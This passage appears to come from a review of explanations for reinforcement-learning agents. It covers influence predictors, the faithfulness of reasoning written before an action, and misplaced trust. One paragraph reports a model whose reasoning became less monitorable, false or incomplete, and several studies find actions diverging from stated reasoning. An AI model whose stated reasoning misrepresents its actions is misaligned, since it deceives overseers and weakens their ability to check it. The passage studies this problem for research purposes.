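Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, get closer to ordinary language. The group includes Mark Riedl, who led the Frogger project. During training, they add a separate model called an influence predictor for each source of reward or penalty, such as a goal or a flight of stairs. For source $c$, it learns

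$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The vertical bars turn a penalty into a positive number, so $U_c$ measures the strength of the influence. If a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the software simulates both routes and compares the influences along them. A template then supplies the word "fear" and produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

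To test whether this teaches people anything true about the agent, the researchers had 81 participants predict its route through a grid with dangerous objects. They rigged the first round so everyone guessed wrong, then showed most participants one type of explanation and asked for two more predictions.

| Explanation | Participants with both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% |
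| Average Q values of the two routes | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Each group had only about 20 people. The difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, but the advantage over the other two explanations was not, although the paper's abstract claims that advantage. No group read rationales from a model trained on people's reasons, which would have been a useful comparison.

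The predictors don't choose the agent's actions, so the researchers also checked how often they matched its choices. Together, the predictors matched the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent with an extra trained classifier. Agreement passed 90 per cent where the influences were strongest. A subtler weakness is that the formula assumes the next step heads towards the stairs, whereas Yau and colleagues' map follows the agent's own preferred step. A high value therefore means that the stairs are easy to reach, not that the agent expects to fall.

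### Words written before the action

A person's reasons could also explain a machine's action if the machine learned to act on them. When an agent writes a thought before it acts, as in Thought Cloning, the thought can change the action. Hu and Clune's agent completed far more of the hardest missions when they replaced its thoughts with the solver's, which is good evidence that the thoughts affected what it did.

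Writing the reasoning before the action doesn't guarantee that the two will match. Dong and colleagues found that phone-operating agents often took an action that didn't match a correct thought. The actions of NVIDIA's driving model became less consistent with its reasoning when training rewarded only the reasoning. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between predictions based on reasoning written before an answer and those based on an explanation written afterwards, though they had expected the former to be better. For GPT-4, precision on yes-or-no questions was 81.1 per cent with reasoning written first and 83.9 per cent with explanations written afterwards. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, the figures were 93.0 and 91.5 per cent respectively.

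Making models more capable may not solve the problem either. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that this model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. Reasoning can become less monitorable because it is false or because it leaves things out. In the ARC-AGI-3 records, at least, Astra's more successful configuration left less evidence of the rules it had recognised.

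Developers can test whether an agent's words affect its actions by editing them. If a Frogger agent writes that it will hop left to catch a log, they can change "left" to "right" in the thought and let the agent continue. If it still hops left, the words probably had little to do with the move. If it hops right, the words can control the action, although something other than its stated reason may have led the agent to write "left".

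### Whether convincing reasons cause misplaced trust

Trust is misplaced when someone relies on an agent in a situation where it is likely to fail. The Frogger studies measured people's confidence, but not whether it was justified. Ehsan and Riedl's robot experiment came closer to measuring misplaced trust, since people took unlabelled Q values as a sign of intelligence without understanding them. Chen and colleagues showed that a convincing explanation can lead to a wrong prediction, which isn't the same as relying on the model too much.

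Better predictions may not make people feel better able to judge an agent. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' survey, explanations from influence predictors had the highest average rating on every question except whether they helped people judge when to trust the agent. Admoni and colleagues leave open whether closer alignment between answers and explanations would improve users' trust.

None of these studies gave people convincing but false reasons for an agent's actions and then measured whether they relied on the agent too much. A direct test could have two groups supervise the same robot, which is sometimes about to fall. One group would read faithful reasons for the robot's actions, and the other would read plausible reasons from a model trained on people. The researchers would count how often each group stopped the robot in time and how often it stopped the robot needlessly. They would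 need both counts because people who completely distrust a robot can prevent every fall by never letting it move.
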